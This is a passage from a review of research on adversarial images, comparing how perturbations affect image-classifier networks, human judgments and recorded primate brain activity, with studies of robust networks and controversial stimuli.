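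pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The exponential turns a moderate lead in score into near certainty. If one label scores 12 points more than each of the other 999, it receives a probability of about 99.4%, even if it describes the image poorly.

This argument shows that people and networks can give different answers even when they perceive images similarly. But both have to face the same restriction, and choosing between two labels, or even among 48, is much easier than choosing among 1,000. Competitive foils make people's task more like the network's, and most of the agreement disappeared when they were used. Similar answers can also come from different perception, so even perfect agreement would not establish a shared competence.

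### What a correct guess requires

Zhou and Firestone accept that people can guess the machine's label by noticing a resemblance, as when a cloud looks like a dog without appearing to be one. They think it unlikely that their participants truly recognised most of the images, and acknowledge that the task may measure reasoning more than perception.

In Experiment 3b, people labelled the images themselves, and average agreement was almost the same as when people guessed the machine's answer. This could mean that people see the patterns as the network does, or that both groups picked the label that matched the image most closely. The instructions in 3b also encouraged picking the closest match, because they asked people what they would choose if they "had to pick a label".

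The fooling images contain no original object for a person to misidentify, so only Experiments 5 to 7 concern perturbations of recognisable things. The answer options in Experiment 5 did not include the digit participants saw. When Harding and colleagues let participants name altered digits freely, the answers were right 94% of the time. In Experiment 6, the patch in the corner often looks like a tiny picture of the target class, so someone who sees a small milk can beside a train could give the machine's answer while still recognising the train.

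These three experiments show that some perturbations contain features that people can see and connect with the target class. Zhou and Firestone expected this to hold mainly for visible perturbations that also fool networks reliably. They doubted that people could see a gibbon in the best-known adversarial image, a panda with faint changes to every pixel, even in a forced choice. In the later paired-image experiments, participants slightly preferred the target class even at ε = 2, but only in comparisons between two versions of one photograph.

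## Visible object features or imperceptible noise

The experiments so far show that perturbations can influence people's answers, but not which properties of the perturbations are responsible. One possibility is that a perturbation adds visible features of the target class, such as a dog's muzzle, which would be unsurprising because people also recognise such features in cartoons. Another is that it contains statistical regularities that look like noise to people but still bias their vision toward that class. This would mean that people are sensitive to patterns they cannot point out.

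### Robust and non-robust features

The idea that apparent noise can carry real information about objects comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its value tends to agree with the label:

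E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A useful feature is also robust if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

The example by Tsipras and colleagues contains both kinds, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, so its average agreement with the label is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An attacker who can shift every value by 0.08 lowers this only to 0.82. The same attacker changes the agreement of the averaged weak features from 0.04 to −0.04.

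Whether a feature is robust depends on how much the attacker may change the image, not on what people can see, so non-robust features need not be invisible. Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless describe them as incomprehensible to humans.

To show that networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. They chose a random label for each photograph, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, perturbed the photograph slightly until a standard network gave it that label, and then relabelled it to match. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs. It correctly classified 63.3% of small colour photographs from ten classes and 87.9% of photographs of the nine kinds of animal that Gaziv and colleagues later used, compared with 10% and 11% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained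 information that also helps to identify real cats.

A small part of this accuracy could have come from visible features, if the perturbations made the dogs look very slightly like cats. A stricter version gave every class one fixed wrong label, so all the images labeled "cat" might be pictures of dogs. A network that relied on visible features would then label real dogs as cats and score below chance. Accuracy fell to 43.7% and 64.4%, still far above chance.

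Ilyas and colleagues also use non-robust features to explain transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar photographs should learn similar features, so a perturbation that alters those features should affect all of the networks. To test this, they trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these images.

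Not every perturbation works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite perturbations that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer. A new network could not learn to classify photographs from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of network weights. An attack on an ensemble should filter out most of them, since a flaw specific to one network does little to fool the others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, reasoning that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone.

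### What the accounts predict for people

If non-robust features were quirks of a photo collection, unrelated to the objects in it, perturbations built from them should affect people no more than other noise of the same size. If perturbations instead contain visible parts of the target, their effect should be strong when people notice those parts and disappear when nobody can see them.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) takes a position between the two. It proposes that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of recognisable features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A piece may look meaningless alone, although it normally appears as part of something people recognise.

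To test this, Springer and colleagues trained networks on relabelled images like those described above, in which only non-robust features were informative. They then tested the networks on images in which only robust features were informative. They made each test image by altering an unrelated picture until a robust network responded to it in nearly the same way as to a test photograph. A network that had learned only quirks unrelated to robust features should score at chance on these images. Accuracy was 21–23% on the ten-class collection and 24–31% on the nine animals. With the stricter relabelling, it was 11–14% and 22–24%, which is slightly above chance for the ten classes and clearly above it for the animals. At least some non-robust features therefore overlap with robust ones.

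This position predicts that people will lean slightly toward the target even when they recognise nothing in the perturbation. It also suggests that robust networks should produce more effective perturbations, because they respond to whole parts as well as fragments. Springer and colleagues confirmed that perturbations from robust networks transfer better between networks, and Gaziv and colleagues later found a much larger advantage with people.

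The features that robust networks use are visible to people even in images made without gradients. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free method to find images that a network treats alike. People recognised the images made with robust networks significantly more often than those made with standard ones. It is harder to say whether the perturbations from standard networks are visible features or noise, because they rarely resemble anything but sometimes influence people.

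### Ensembles and the artificial retina

Elsayed and colleagues thought that the details of the attack determined how meaningful a perturbation looked. They pointed to earlier images that other researchers had optimised to fool networks from many viewpoints. One was a cat altered to be classified as a computer, with features that looked computer-like to people. Another was a printed patch that looked somewhat like a toaster and made networks output that label. A perturbation that must work under many conditions may need to look more like the target object.

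Their own evidence about the 2018 attack was one photograph of a cat, which they perturbed toward "dog" in several ways. The result looked like a dog when they used all ten networks and the retina layer. It looked much less like one as they removed networks from the ensemble, or when they removed the retina layer. Even an ε of 8 made the cat look more like a dog.

This comparison is an illustration rather than a measurement. The researchers judged the pictures themselves, and they chose a cat that already looked rather like a dog so that subtle changes would be easier to see. They did not use the picture in the experiment. They called the comparison preliminary and listed the effects of ensembling, the retina layer and ε as open questions.

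Veerabadran and colleagues tested the retina layer again in 2023 and did not detect a reliably strong increase in human bias from adding it. One possible reason is that the layer assumes people look at the centre of the image from a known distance, which is not true of online participants, who can move their eyes. Another is that the random rotations and changes of scale in the 2023 attack may already have removed much of the fine detail that the layer was designed to suppress.

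How much ensemble size matters is less clear, because no experiment has varied it while measuring people's responses. Gaziv and colleagues found no targeted effect from a single standard network, but their task was less sensitive than those in the ensemble studies. Veerabadran and colleagues found a small bias with ensembles of only two closely related networks, so a large and varied ensemble is evidently not essential.

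### Attention networks and edges

Veerabadran and colleagues used those two-network ensembles to compare convolutional networks with self-attention networks. Convolutional networks, the type that Elsayed and colleagues attacked, apply the same small filters across an image and combine neighbouring regions step by step. Self-attention networks divide the image into patches and can combine information from distant patches at any stage. The ensembles, one of each type, were trained on the same photographs, and both classified between 86% and 87% of ImageNet test images correctly.

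The researchers first repeated Experiment 4, with its alternating questions. People chose the predicted version on 52.5% of trials with attention networks and 51.5% with convolutional ones. Both results were above chance (p < 0.001), but the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.062).

Experiment 5 compared the two types directly. Both versions of a photograph now had the same target, such as "cat", but one perturbation came from the attention networks and the other from the convolutional ones. When asked which version looked more cat-like, 396 participants favoured the attention networks' images. The 95% confidence interval for how often they chose these images was about 60–63%, or 10 to 13 percentage points above chance. Cohen's d, the average preference divided by its standard deviation across participants, was 0.91. If preferences followed a normal distribution, about 82%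 of people would lean toward the attention networks' images.

The preference is surprisingly large, given that the same types of network differed by only one point in the repeat of Experiment 4. Perturbation sizes may have differed between the tests, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Experiment 5 also did not use a reversed question as a control. Both images had the same target, so a participant who found one version sharper or more elaborate could choose it whether the question was about cats or bottles. The preference may therefore reflect a general liking for one kind of perturbation as well as a stronger resemblance to the target.

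Veerabadran and colleagues found no credible difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets of images, which rules out the simplest explanations of this kind. They then smoothed each perturbation with a filter that preserves strong edges, ran a standard edge detector on the result and counted the edge elements. Perturbations from the attention networks contained significantly more of them (d = 0.68). The difference in edge count also predicted which image people chose, but only weakly (Spearman correlation 0.16, 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.25). Squaring the correlation suggests that edges account for roughly 2.6% of the variation in choices.

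The attention networks also relied more on shape. When an object's shape and texture conflicted, they classified the object by its shape 46.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional networks. Veerabadran and colleagues take this as a sign that networks that use shape are closer to human vision. But the edge count does not show that the perturbations contain the shape of a cat, because the edges often follow contours already in the photograph. They may make an omelette's outline clearer without adding an ear or a paw.

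From these results, the researchers conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to higher-order statistics of natural images. These statistics describe relations among many pixels, such as the way short edges line up along a contour, whereas low-order statistics, such as average brightness and contrast, describe pixels individually or in pairs. The researchers base this conclusion partly on evidence that a shared architecture is unlikely to be the main cause, since attention networks are built quite differently from the visual cortex but predict people's choices at least as well as convolutional networks do. The experiments do not identify which statistics matter. Some could be plainly visible, as a strong contour is, so the conclusion is compatible with both visible features and noise-like ones.

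### Noticeable, meaningful and class-changing

Much of the disagreement about "visible" perturbations comes from treating three properties as one. A perturbation is noticeable if people can tell that someone has altered the image. It is meaningful if people's answers depend on its target class. It is class-changing if people with enough time name the target instead of the original object. Random noise can be noticeable without being meaningful. A milk can in the corner of a photograph of a train is noticeable and meaningful, but it is not class-changing because people still name the train.

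In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) measured how often people notice perturbations. They recruited 330 people online, showed each of them 50 photographs of birds one at a time, and asked whether each image had been perturbed. Ten photographs were clean, and the other 40 were perturbed versions of the same ten at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8. Participants had seen examples beforehand, including one at ε = 1 to warn them that the task could be hard.

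People almost always missed the smallest perturbations. They identified a majority of those at ε = 4 and over 80% of those at ε = 8. These rates depend partly on how readily people call any image perturbed. In signal detection theory, a standard way to separate sensitivity from such a tendency, the measure is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of altered images that people call altered, F is the share of clean images that they call altered, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. If H is 80%, d′ is 1.7 when F is 20% but only 0.8 when F is 50%. Redgrave and Czajka show F in a chart but do not combine it with H in this way.

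*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports pilot data consistent with this, in which perturbations with ε = 5 were below the threshold at which people detect noise. If that ε is an L2 budget, as is common in work on robust networks, it equals a root-mean-square change of about 3.3 levels on a 224 × 224 image. That would fall between the sizes people mostly missed in the bird photographs and the sizes they mostly noticed.

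The table uses these thresholds to compare the main sets of images by their root-mean-square change, which cannot exceed ε and is about 20 levels for the L2 budget of 30.

| Images | Largest root-mean-square change (levels out of 255) | Noticeable | Meaningful | Class-changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, ε = 32 | 32 | Yes | Yes, in a brief glimpse | Seldom |
| 2023, ε = 2 | 2 | Seldom | Slightly, in a forced comparison | No |
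| 2023, ε = 16 | 16 | Very probably | Slightly, in a forced comparison | Seldom |
| Standard network, L2 budget of 30 | 20 | Very probably | No detectable effect | Seldom |
| Robust network, L2 budget of 30 | 20 | Very probably | Strongly | Often |

The "very probably" entries are estimates from the bird experiment, where people already detected most perturbations at ε = 8. They are least certain for the robust network, because an added fin or beak may look too natural for a viewer to suspect an alteration.

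The size of a perturbation does not alone determine its effect. The last two rows have the same budget, but only the robust network's images led people to choose the target. The 2018 perturbations could be larger than either and usually left the original animal recognisable. Visible features are the natural explanation for the robust network's results, since people chose the target from nine options and, according to Gaziv and colleagues, could recognise combined features of two animals in some images.

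The best evidence for noise-like regularities is the bias at ε = 2, a perturbation size at which people seldom notice an alteration. But participants agreed with the prediction on only 52% of trials, as they would if they saw something decisive on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52). Elsayed and colleagues had noticed that perturbations make use of dark regions of an image, where a small change in pixel value can look larger. Occasional glimpses of such changes could produce the whole bias at ε = 2, even if most perturbations of that size are invisible.

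The detection rates cannot exclude this, because they come from other photographs and from a task that showed one image at a time, and two versions are easier to compare side by side. Researchers could test this directly by asking each participant, for every pair, which image looks more like a cat and whether they can see any difference. If the bias persisted for pairs that people could not tell apart, visible features could not explain it.

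### Whether the picture has become a picture of the target

A further objection is that the robust network's images may not fool people. If most people call a perturbed photograph a dog, it may have become a picture of a dog, so their answer would be correct.

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues defined an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, and pointed out that a mistake is not the same as a departure from human judgment. Whether a number is prime, for example, has a correct answer regardless of what people say. The correct label is harder to determine for a perturbed photograph, because it probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, and its true class is unclear. They therefore kept the clean image's label as the correct one and assumed that their perturbations were too small to change it.

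They justified the assumption by appealing to what people see when they have unlimited time. If an unhurried viewer still sees a spider where a hurried one reported a snake, the hurried viewer made a mistake. This standard is reasonable because the unhurried viewer gets more information from the same image, but it helps little with borderline cases, such as their illustrative cat that still looked like a dog after long viewing.

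The standard fails completely when unhurried viewers change their answers, because no human judge is better informed than they are. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledged that work on people without a time limit would need a better source of truth than human labels. Gaziv and colleagues did not provide one. They scored each answer against the label of the starting photograph and put the word "errors" in quotation marks. When 90% of answers no longer name the original animal, this rule counts them all as wrong, but a sceptic can reply that the label is wrong instead.

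One response is to classify an image by its origin, so that a photograph of a dog still counts as a dog however its pixels are later changed. But by the same rule, a canvas on which an artist has painted a cat over a dog would still count as a dog. The rule also can't be applied to the images that Gaziv and colleagues made from random noise, because they had no original object.

Another response relies on pixel distance, which is a poor guide to what a picture shows. An image within an L2 distance of 30 from its original is still far closer to it than to a typical photograph of anything else, and Gaziv and colleagues stress this closeness when they describe the changes in perception as surprising. But moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change it a great deal by this measure without changing its subject, while a few well-placed strokes can turn one handwritten digit into another.

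One can also accept the objection and drop the claim that people were fooled. Gaziv and colleagues set out to test whether human categories are stable under small changes to an image, and their results show that they are not, whichever label is correct. On this reading, the robust network provided an efficient way to redraw a dog as a frog. That still reveals something about human vision, because random noise and blending with real photographs did not have this effect at the same budget.

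The objection is weak against the 2023 experiments with paired images. Veerabadran and colleagues argue that changes as small as theirs are unlikely to turn a picture into a true instance of the target, and people made few errors when they classified single images. But choosing one of two omelettes as more cat-like isn't a mistake either, since neither is a cat, so these experiments avoid the dispute by measuring a preference instead of an error.

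Ilyas and colleagues argue that if non-robust features predict cats in ordinary photographs, a network that answers "cat" because of them is responding to real evidence, even though people give that evidence little or no weight. The answer counts as a mistake because people decided which changes to an image should matter, which is why they call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon."

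## Recordings from monkey and human brains

Recordings of brain activity can show whether the visual system responds to a perturbed image as it does to real pictures of the target class. They provide different evidence from a person's answer, which cannot settle whether calling a perturbed picture of a dog a frog is a mistake. The most detailed recordings come from the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, the last stage of the pathway that the brain uses to recognise objects.

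### Turning one kind of face into another

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, looked for small changes that would switch a picture's category for monkey neurons and for people. They tried to turn human faces into monkey faces, monkey faces into human faces, and brown noise (a random, cloudy texture) into human faces. They compared four approaches:

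- They blended each picture with the most similar of 250 real pictures from the target class, in some cases after shifting, scaling or rotating that picture to improve the fit.
- They used CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate one kind of picture into another, and blended the original with the translation.
- They attacked an ensemble of 14 standard networks, much as in the 2018 study, after training the networks to recognise the two kinds of face.
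- They attacked a model of the monkey brain, which consisted of one standard network and a mapping from its internal features to the recorded responses of 22 neurons.

The attack on the brain model did not use the network's category labels. If M(x′) is the pattern of responses that the model predicts for the altered image x′, and P is the average recorded pattern for real pictures of the target class, the attack minimises

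‖M(x′) − P‖²

The root-mean-square change ranged from about 14 to 28 levels out of 255, so the largest perturbations were easy to see. They were also large enough for a roughly equal blend of a human face and the closest monkey face, so blending was a strong competing method.

The team recorded from two monkeys with electrodes in face patches, small regions whose neurons respond strongly to faces. The monkeys only had to look at a dot while each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, so the study has no data on how they would have categorised the images. The researchers trained a classifier to identify each image's category from the neurons' responses. It was right for about 98% of new, unaltered human and monkey faces. They counted a perturbation as successful if the classifier assigned the neurons' response to the target category.

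People recruited online saw the images for at least a second, without a visual mask, and chose between two labels. The team kept only participants who labelled more than 95% of the unaltered images correctly. The table gives the success rates for the largest perturbations. The control images had either untargeted damage, such as blur, or perturbations flipped upside down.

| Direction | Neurons, best method | Neurons, best control | People, best method | People, best control |
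|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% (CycleGAN) | 16% | 64% (brain model) | 14% |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% (aligned blend) | Also high | 77% (aligned blend) | 31% |
| Brown noise to human face | 91% (aligned blend) | 16% | 94% (simple blend) | 18% |

The results for people are clearer than those for neurons. When the team altered human faces, a flipped CycleGAN perturbation affected the neurons about as much as an unflipped one. When they altered monkey faces, ordinary damage to the image was enough to make the neurons respond as if to human faces. Only the noise images affected the neurons strongly in a way that the controls could not explain, and those images contained no original object to compete with the target.

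The attack on the ensemble of standard networks had almost no effect on neurons or people in any of the three directions. With brown noise, the classifier detected a face in the neurons' responses to 0.6% of the ensemble's images, compared with 0.4% of the unaltered ones. The networks changed their answers for half of the faces after a root-mean-square change of 1.4 to 2.1 levels. People needed a change of 23 to 27 levels, even with the best method for each direction. Yuan and colleagues describe this gap as more than a hundredfold, but they measure squared changes. In pixel values, the gap is 11- to 19-fold.

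The attack on the brain model also followed gradients through a standard network, yet it worked best at making people see human faces as monkey faces. A standard network's features can therefore guide an effective perturbation when the target is a recorded pattern of brain activity instead of the network's own label. The ensemble's failure does not rule out a weak influence, because a shift of a few percentage points could go undetected with four or five answers per image in an easy task.

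The recordings also test the 2018 hypothesis that feedback in the brain protects people who have time to look. If feedback corrected an initial error, the neurons should first have responded as if to the target class and then recovered. Yuan and colleagues divided the responses into successive 10-millisecond windows and found no consistent evidence that the ensemble's perturbations worked better early on.

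The responses of monkey neurons predicted human answers well. Among the images with the largest perturbations, those that succeeded with neurons also tended to succeed with people, about as consistently as the differences between individuals allowed. The networks' responses to the same images usually agreed less well with those of the neurons or the people.

### Scans of people

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, each containing a very large number of neurons. In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks and humans* (2019), Han, Yoon and colleagues used fMRI to scan 14 people as they looked at 48 pictures of faces and objects. Each picture appeared in four versions. One was unaltered, one had random noise, and two had perturbations from different attacks that made a standard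 network label the picture "gibbon".

To compare the brain with the network, the researchers first calculated how differently each brain area responded to every pair of pictures:

d_jk = 1 − corr(b_j, b_k)

Here b_j and b_k are the patterns of activity for pictures j and k. They did the same for each layer of the network, then checked whether the pairs ranked similarly in the brain and the network. This method shows whether two systems group pictures in the same way, without matching individual neurons to network units.

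In several visual areas, the brain's grouping of the adversarial pictures weakly but significantly resembled the network's grouping of the unaltered ones, while the brain's grouping of the noisy pictures did not. Han and colleagues conclude that the brain may represent adversarial perturbations differently from random noise, but they do not report testing this difference directly. The brain's grouping of the unaltered pictures also did not significantly resemble the network's grouping of the same pictures, although a resemblance would be most expected there. The data were noisy, and each person saw each version of a picture only twice. The team also matched the strength of the random noise to the perturbations by eye, so the adversarial and noisy pictures may have differed in the strength of the alteration as well as its pattern.

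Participants pressed a button whenever two successive pictures were both animate or both inanimate. Their average accuracy was between 96.6% and 99.2% for all four versions, with no significant differences between them. However, this task could hardly have detected a shift toward "gibbon", because half of the pictures showed human or animal faces, and a face that looked like a gibbon would still have been animate.

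For *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks and the Human Brain* (2021), Zhang, Duan and colleagues scanned only three people, one of them an author. The participants saw 40 photographs, 40 slightly perturbed versions that AlexNet mislabelled, and 40 noise-like fooling images that AlexNet gave the same labels as the photographs. In early visual areas, images that looked more alike to people generally produced more similar responses. A model that predicted brain responses to the ordinary photographs also predicted responses to the perturbed versions, but not to the fooling images.

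This suggests that the perturbations left the brain's response to the original picture mostly intact. The response could still have shifted slightly toward the target class, since the comparison was with the original photographs. The researchers also had a second set of perturbed pictures, made with gradients, but did not use it in the scanner because people could hardly see the changes, and they reasoned that it would be like showing the same picture twice. This assumes that the brain does not register what people fail to notice. In the preprint of the same title, however, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018) say that a gradient attack produced the images in the experiment, which contradicts this account.

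### Why a neural difference is not enough

Han and colleagues suggest that a perturbation may register in early visual areas and then lose its influence at a later stage. A simple model of a decision shows how this could happen. Suppose that later brain areas choose between "cat" and "dog" by adding up neural responses r with weights w, and settle on "cat" when

w · r + b > 0

where b is a constant. If an adversarial image and a noisy one produce responses that differ by Δr, the totals differ by w · Δr. When Δr is zero everywhere, the brain has no information that separates the two images, so no answer can depend on which one the person saw. An effect on behaviour therefore requires some neural difference.

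But neural responses can differ without affecting behaviour. The changes may occur in neurons that don't contribute to the decision, or changes in some neurons may cancel changes in others, so that w · Δr is zero. Even when the total shifts, the answer stays the same if the total was far from the boundary, as it probably is for a clear photograph.

Neural differences are also easy to produce. Neurons in early visual areas respond to contrast and edges at particular places, so two visibly different noise patterns should produce different responses, whatever their target classes. A scan may miss a real difference, however, because each measurement averages over so many neurons. A stronger test would check whether the images move neural responses toward the target class more than a flipped control does, and whether the same images change people's answers. Yuan and colleagues came closest to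 this, although they recorded neurons in monkeys and answers from people.

### The sensitivity of single sites

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, measured how far a perturbation can change the activity at a single site in the brain, where an electrode picks up a few neighbouring neurons. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of one monkey. For a site with response r to image x, they defined its sensitivity at an L2 budget B as the largest change that any allowed perturbation δ can cause:

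s(x, B) = max_{‖δ‖ ≤ B} |r(x) − r(x + δ)|

They averaged this over images and divided it by the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered images, which put neurons and network units on a common scale.

Nobody can compute the true maximum for a neuron, so the team searched for it with a robust ResNet-50 fitted to the recorded responses. Each day, they computed new perturbations for each site, showed them to the monkey and used the responses to improve the model. At a budget of 1, the effect of the perturbations grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days.

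A neuron's response varies even when the same image appears twice, so an average of absolute changes would be positive even if the perturbations did nothing. Guo and colleagues therefore counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise. Random variation then tends to cancel out.

The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of two robust networks. The measured sensitivity of the sites is a lower bound, because a better model might find more effective perturbations.

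The team also perturbed pictures from the categories to which each site responded least. At a budget of 10, or a root-mean-square change of about 6.6 levels, 17 sites averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for real pictures from their preferred categories. Yet the perturbed pictures usually did not look like those categories to the researchers.

Even perturbations with a budget of 1 changed the neurons' activity. In a separate experiment, 50 people saw two images in quick succession and judged whether they were identical. For perturbations of this size, they were right 51% of the time, which is close to chance. If human neurons are as sensitive as this monkey's, they can respond to changes that people can barely detect.

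Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why human vision still seems stable. Recognition may be less robust than it appears, or the brain may correct the error by combining signals from many neurons or by processing them further at a later stage. The 2023 experiment with nine possible answers supports the first explanation for larger perturbations (a budget of 30). The second is still plausible for small ones, because even a large change at one site contributes only one term to the sum w · Δr.

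### Steering groups of sites with robust networks

Perturbations designed with robust networks can also shift the activity of several sites in a chosen direction. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from groups of about ten sites in the inferior temporal cortex of three monkeys. On the first day, they measured responses to at least 10,000 photographs, and overnight they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those responses. On the second day, they showed the monkeys new photographs with and without perturbations designed using the model.

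For each photograph, they split the measured change in activity, Δ, into an intended and an unintended part. If u is the chosen direction and n is the number of sites, the two parts are

intended = Δ · u

unintended = ‖Δ − (Δ · u)u‖ / √(n − 1)

Dividing by √(n − 1) makes the unintended change comparable with the intended one, whatever the number of sites. The intended change averaged 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal responses, about two and a half times the unintended change. The model predicted fairly well which directions would be easiest to achieve, but it overestimated the size of the changes. The method worked about as well when the monkeys saw a rapid sequence of views of one scene, which imitated natural eye movements.

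These measured responses show that a robust network can predict how small changes to an image will affect real neurons. But Gaziv and colleagues designed the perturbations to produce particular patterns of neural activity, not to push the image toward a category such as "cat", and they did not test whether the perturbations changed what the monkeys perceived. They describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible based on their own inspection of the images.

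It is less certain that standard networks would have failed at the same task. The ensemble that Yuan and colleagues attacked used no neural data, whereas the two later studies fitted their robust networks to the same sites they were trying to influence. This fitting could explain part of the later studies' success. Guo and colleagues provide some evidence that adversarial training itself matters. They compared versions of ResNet-50 with different adversarial training budgets, and perturbations from the version trained at a budget of 2 transferred best to the neurons, even before any fitting.

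*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* compares standard and robust networks directly, but only with model predictions. It used existing scans of four people viewing 1,000 ordinary photographs. The researchers fitted 14 pre-trained networks, and several robust ones, to the responses of brain areas selective for faces, bodies or scenes. The resulting models predicted these responses about equally well.

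With an L2 budget of 5, an attack on a model built from a standard network drastically changed that model's prediction but had little effect on other models' predictions. Perturbations from robust networks transferred better, especially to other robust networks. When the researchers allowed larger changes, these perturbations also made the pictures look more like what the brain area favours, such as more face-like for the area that favours faces.

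Agreement between robust networks could reflect their similar training rather than anything they share with the brain. The study did not record anyone's response to the perturbed images, so its claim that robust networks capture the brain's sensitivities is still a prediction. Scanning people while they look at images perturbed using both kinds of network would test it.

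## Images on which networks and people disagree

When a perturbation shifts a network's answer and a person's answer in the same direction, the two must respond to some of the same features. Transfer experiments can't establish that they also represent the category in the same way, or even place its boundary (the line between images that belong to the category and images that don't) in the same place, because these experiments only test images made by pushing a network toward a category. Several groups have therefore searched for images that networks and people classify differently.

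### Controversial stimuli

Agreement on ordinary photographs is weak evidence that a network and people draw the same boundary between categories. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. The network would agree with people on most photographs, even though no person would classify the animals by camera traces.

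Controversial stimuli are images made so that two networks confidently give different answers to them. People can't agree with both networks, so a clear human answer always counts against at least one of them. The method also avoids the dispute over whether a heavily perturbed image of a dog still shows a dog, because making the images doesn't require assuming a correct label.

For networks A and B and categories a and b, the team gave each image x the score

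c(x) = min{ p_A(a | x), 1 − p_A(b | x), p_B(b | x), 1 − p_B(a | x) }

where p_A(a | x) is the probability, according to network A, that the image contains category a. The score is high only if A detects a but not b while B detects b but not a. The search started from random noise, followed the gradient of the score, and counted as successful if the score reached 0.75.

In one experiment, 30 people saw 720 controversial images made with nine classifiers of handwritten digits, along with 100 ordinary digits. They rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present, so they could also answer that there was no digit. Another 60 people did the same for small colour photographs and seven classifiers.

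Images that were controversial between two standard networks usually looked meaningless to people, which counts against both networks. When one of the digit networks was adversarially trained with an L2 limit, the images showed traces of real digits, and people tended to agree with that network. For colour photographs, the robust networks predicted people's ratings better than the standard ones. Only a hybrid network that also learned which images are likely to occur did better overall, but it had no significant advantage on the controversial images alone.

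Adversarial training seems to move a network's boundaries closer to people's, which fits the success of robust networks in steering human answers. But no classifier in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

### Four robust networks and 60 people

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) set out to measure that gap for networks trained on ImageNet. They note that the earlier method often produced unrecognisable images when both networks were robust. These images test category boundaries less directly, because classifiers learn to tell kinds of object apart, not objects from static.

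The team therefore made its images with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers and a choice of category into a picture resembling an ImageNet photograph. The search varied 128 of these numbers, plus two that set the mixture of the categories. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm tried 22 candidates and moved toward those with the lowest value of

−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

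where f₁ and f₂ are the two networks' probabilities, and A and B are the different categories assigned to them. This value approaches zero only when each network is nearly certain of its own category.

The generator makes each image from scratch rather than slightly altering a photograph, so no limit such as ε applies. The four networks were adversarially trained with an ε of 4, which gives no direct guidance about images further than that from the training photographs.

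Two of the networks were convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two used self-attention (ViT-B and Swin-L). The team searched for images for each combination of one of the six network pairs with an ordered pair of categories. There were eight categories, including lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. The team kept the three most controversial images for each combination, 1,008 in all.

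Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, with ten people per image. They had no time limit, and they chose between the two networks' categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the labels came from networks, so unlike participants in some earlier experiments, they had no reason to guess a machine's answer.

| Prediction of a person's answer | Images | Average agreement |
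|---|---|---|
| One of the four networks | Those aimed at that network | 48.6–51.3% |
| One of the four networks | Those aimed at two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| One of 17 further robust networks | All | 67.3% |
| Another participant | All | 81.3% |
| Majority answer of the nine other participants | Those aimed at one of the four networks | 85.0–86.8% |

None of the four networks differed significantly from chance on images aimed at them. Ambiguous pictures do not explain this, because even when all ten participants gave the same answer, the networks matched it on 45.3–54.5% of trials. When a participant was certain, the networks matched that participant's answer on 48.0–52.6% of trials, while the majority answer of the other participants matched it on about 93%.

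A measure that also uses people's confidence and the strength of the networks' preferences gave a slightly more favourable result. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no correspondence, ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L 0.15, both significantly above 0. The self-attention networks' scores did not differ significantly from 0. On images aimed at other networks, both convolutional networks also scored higher than either self-attention network. In the 2023 experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, by contrast, people found perturbations from attention networks more cat-like. The two studies used different networks and tasks, and neither isolates the effect of architecture.

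### Why chance agreement was not forced

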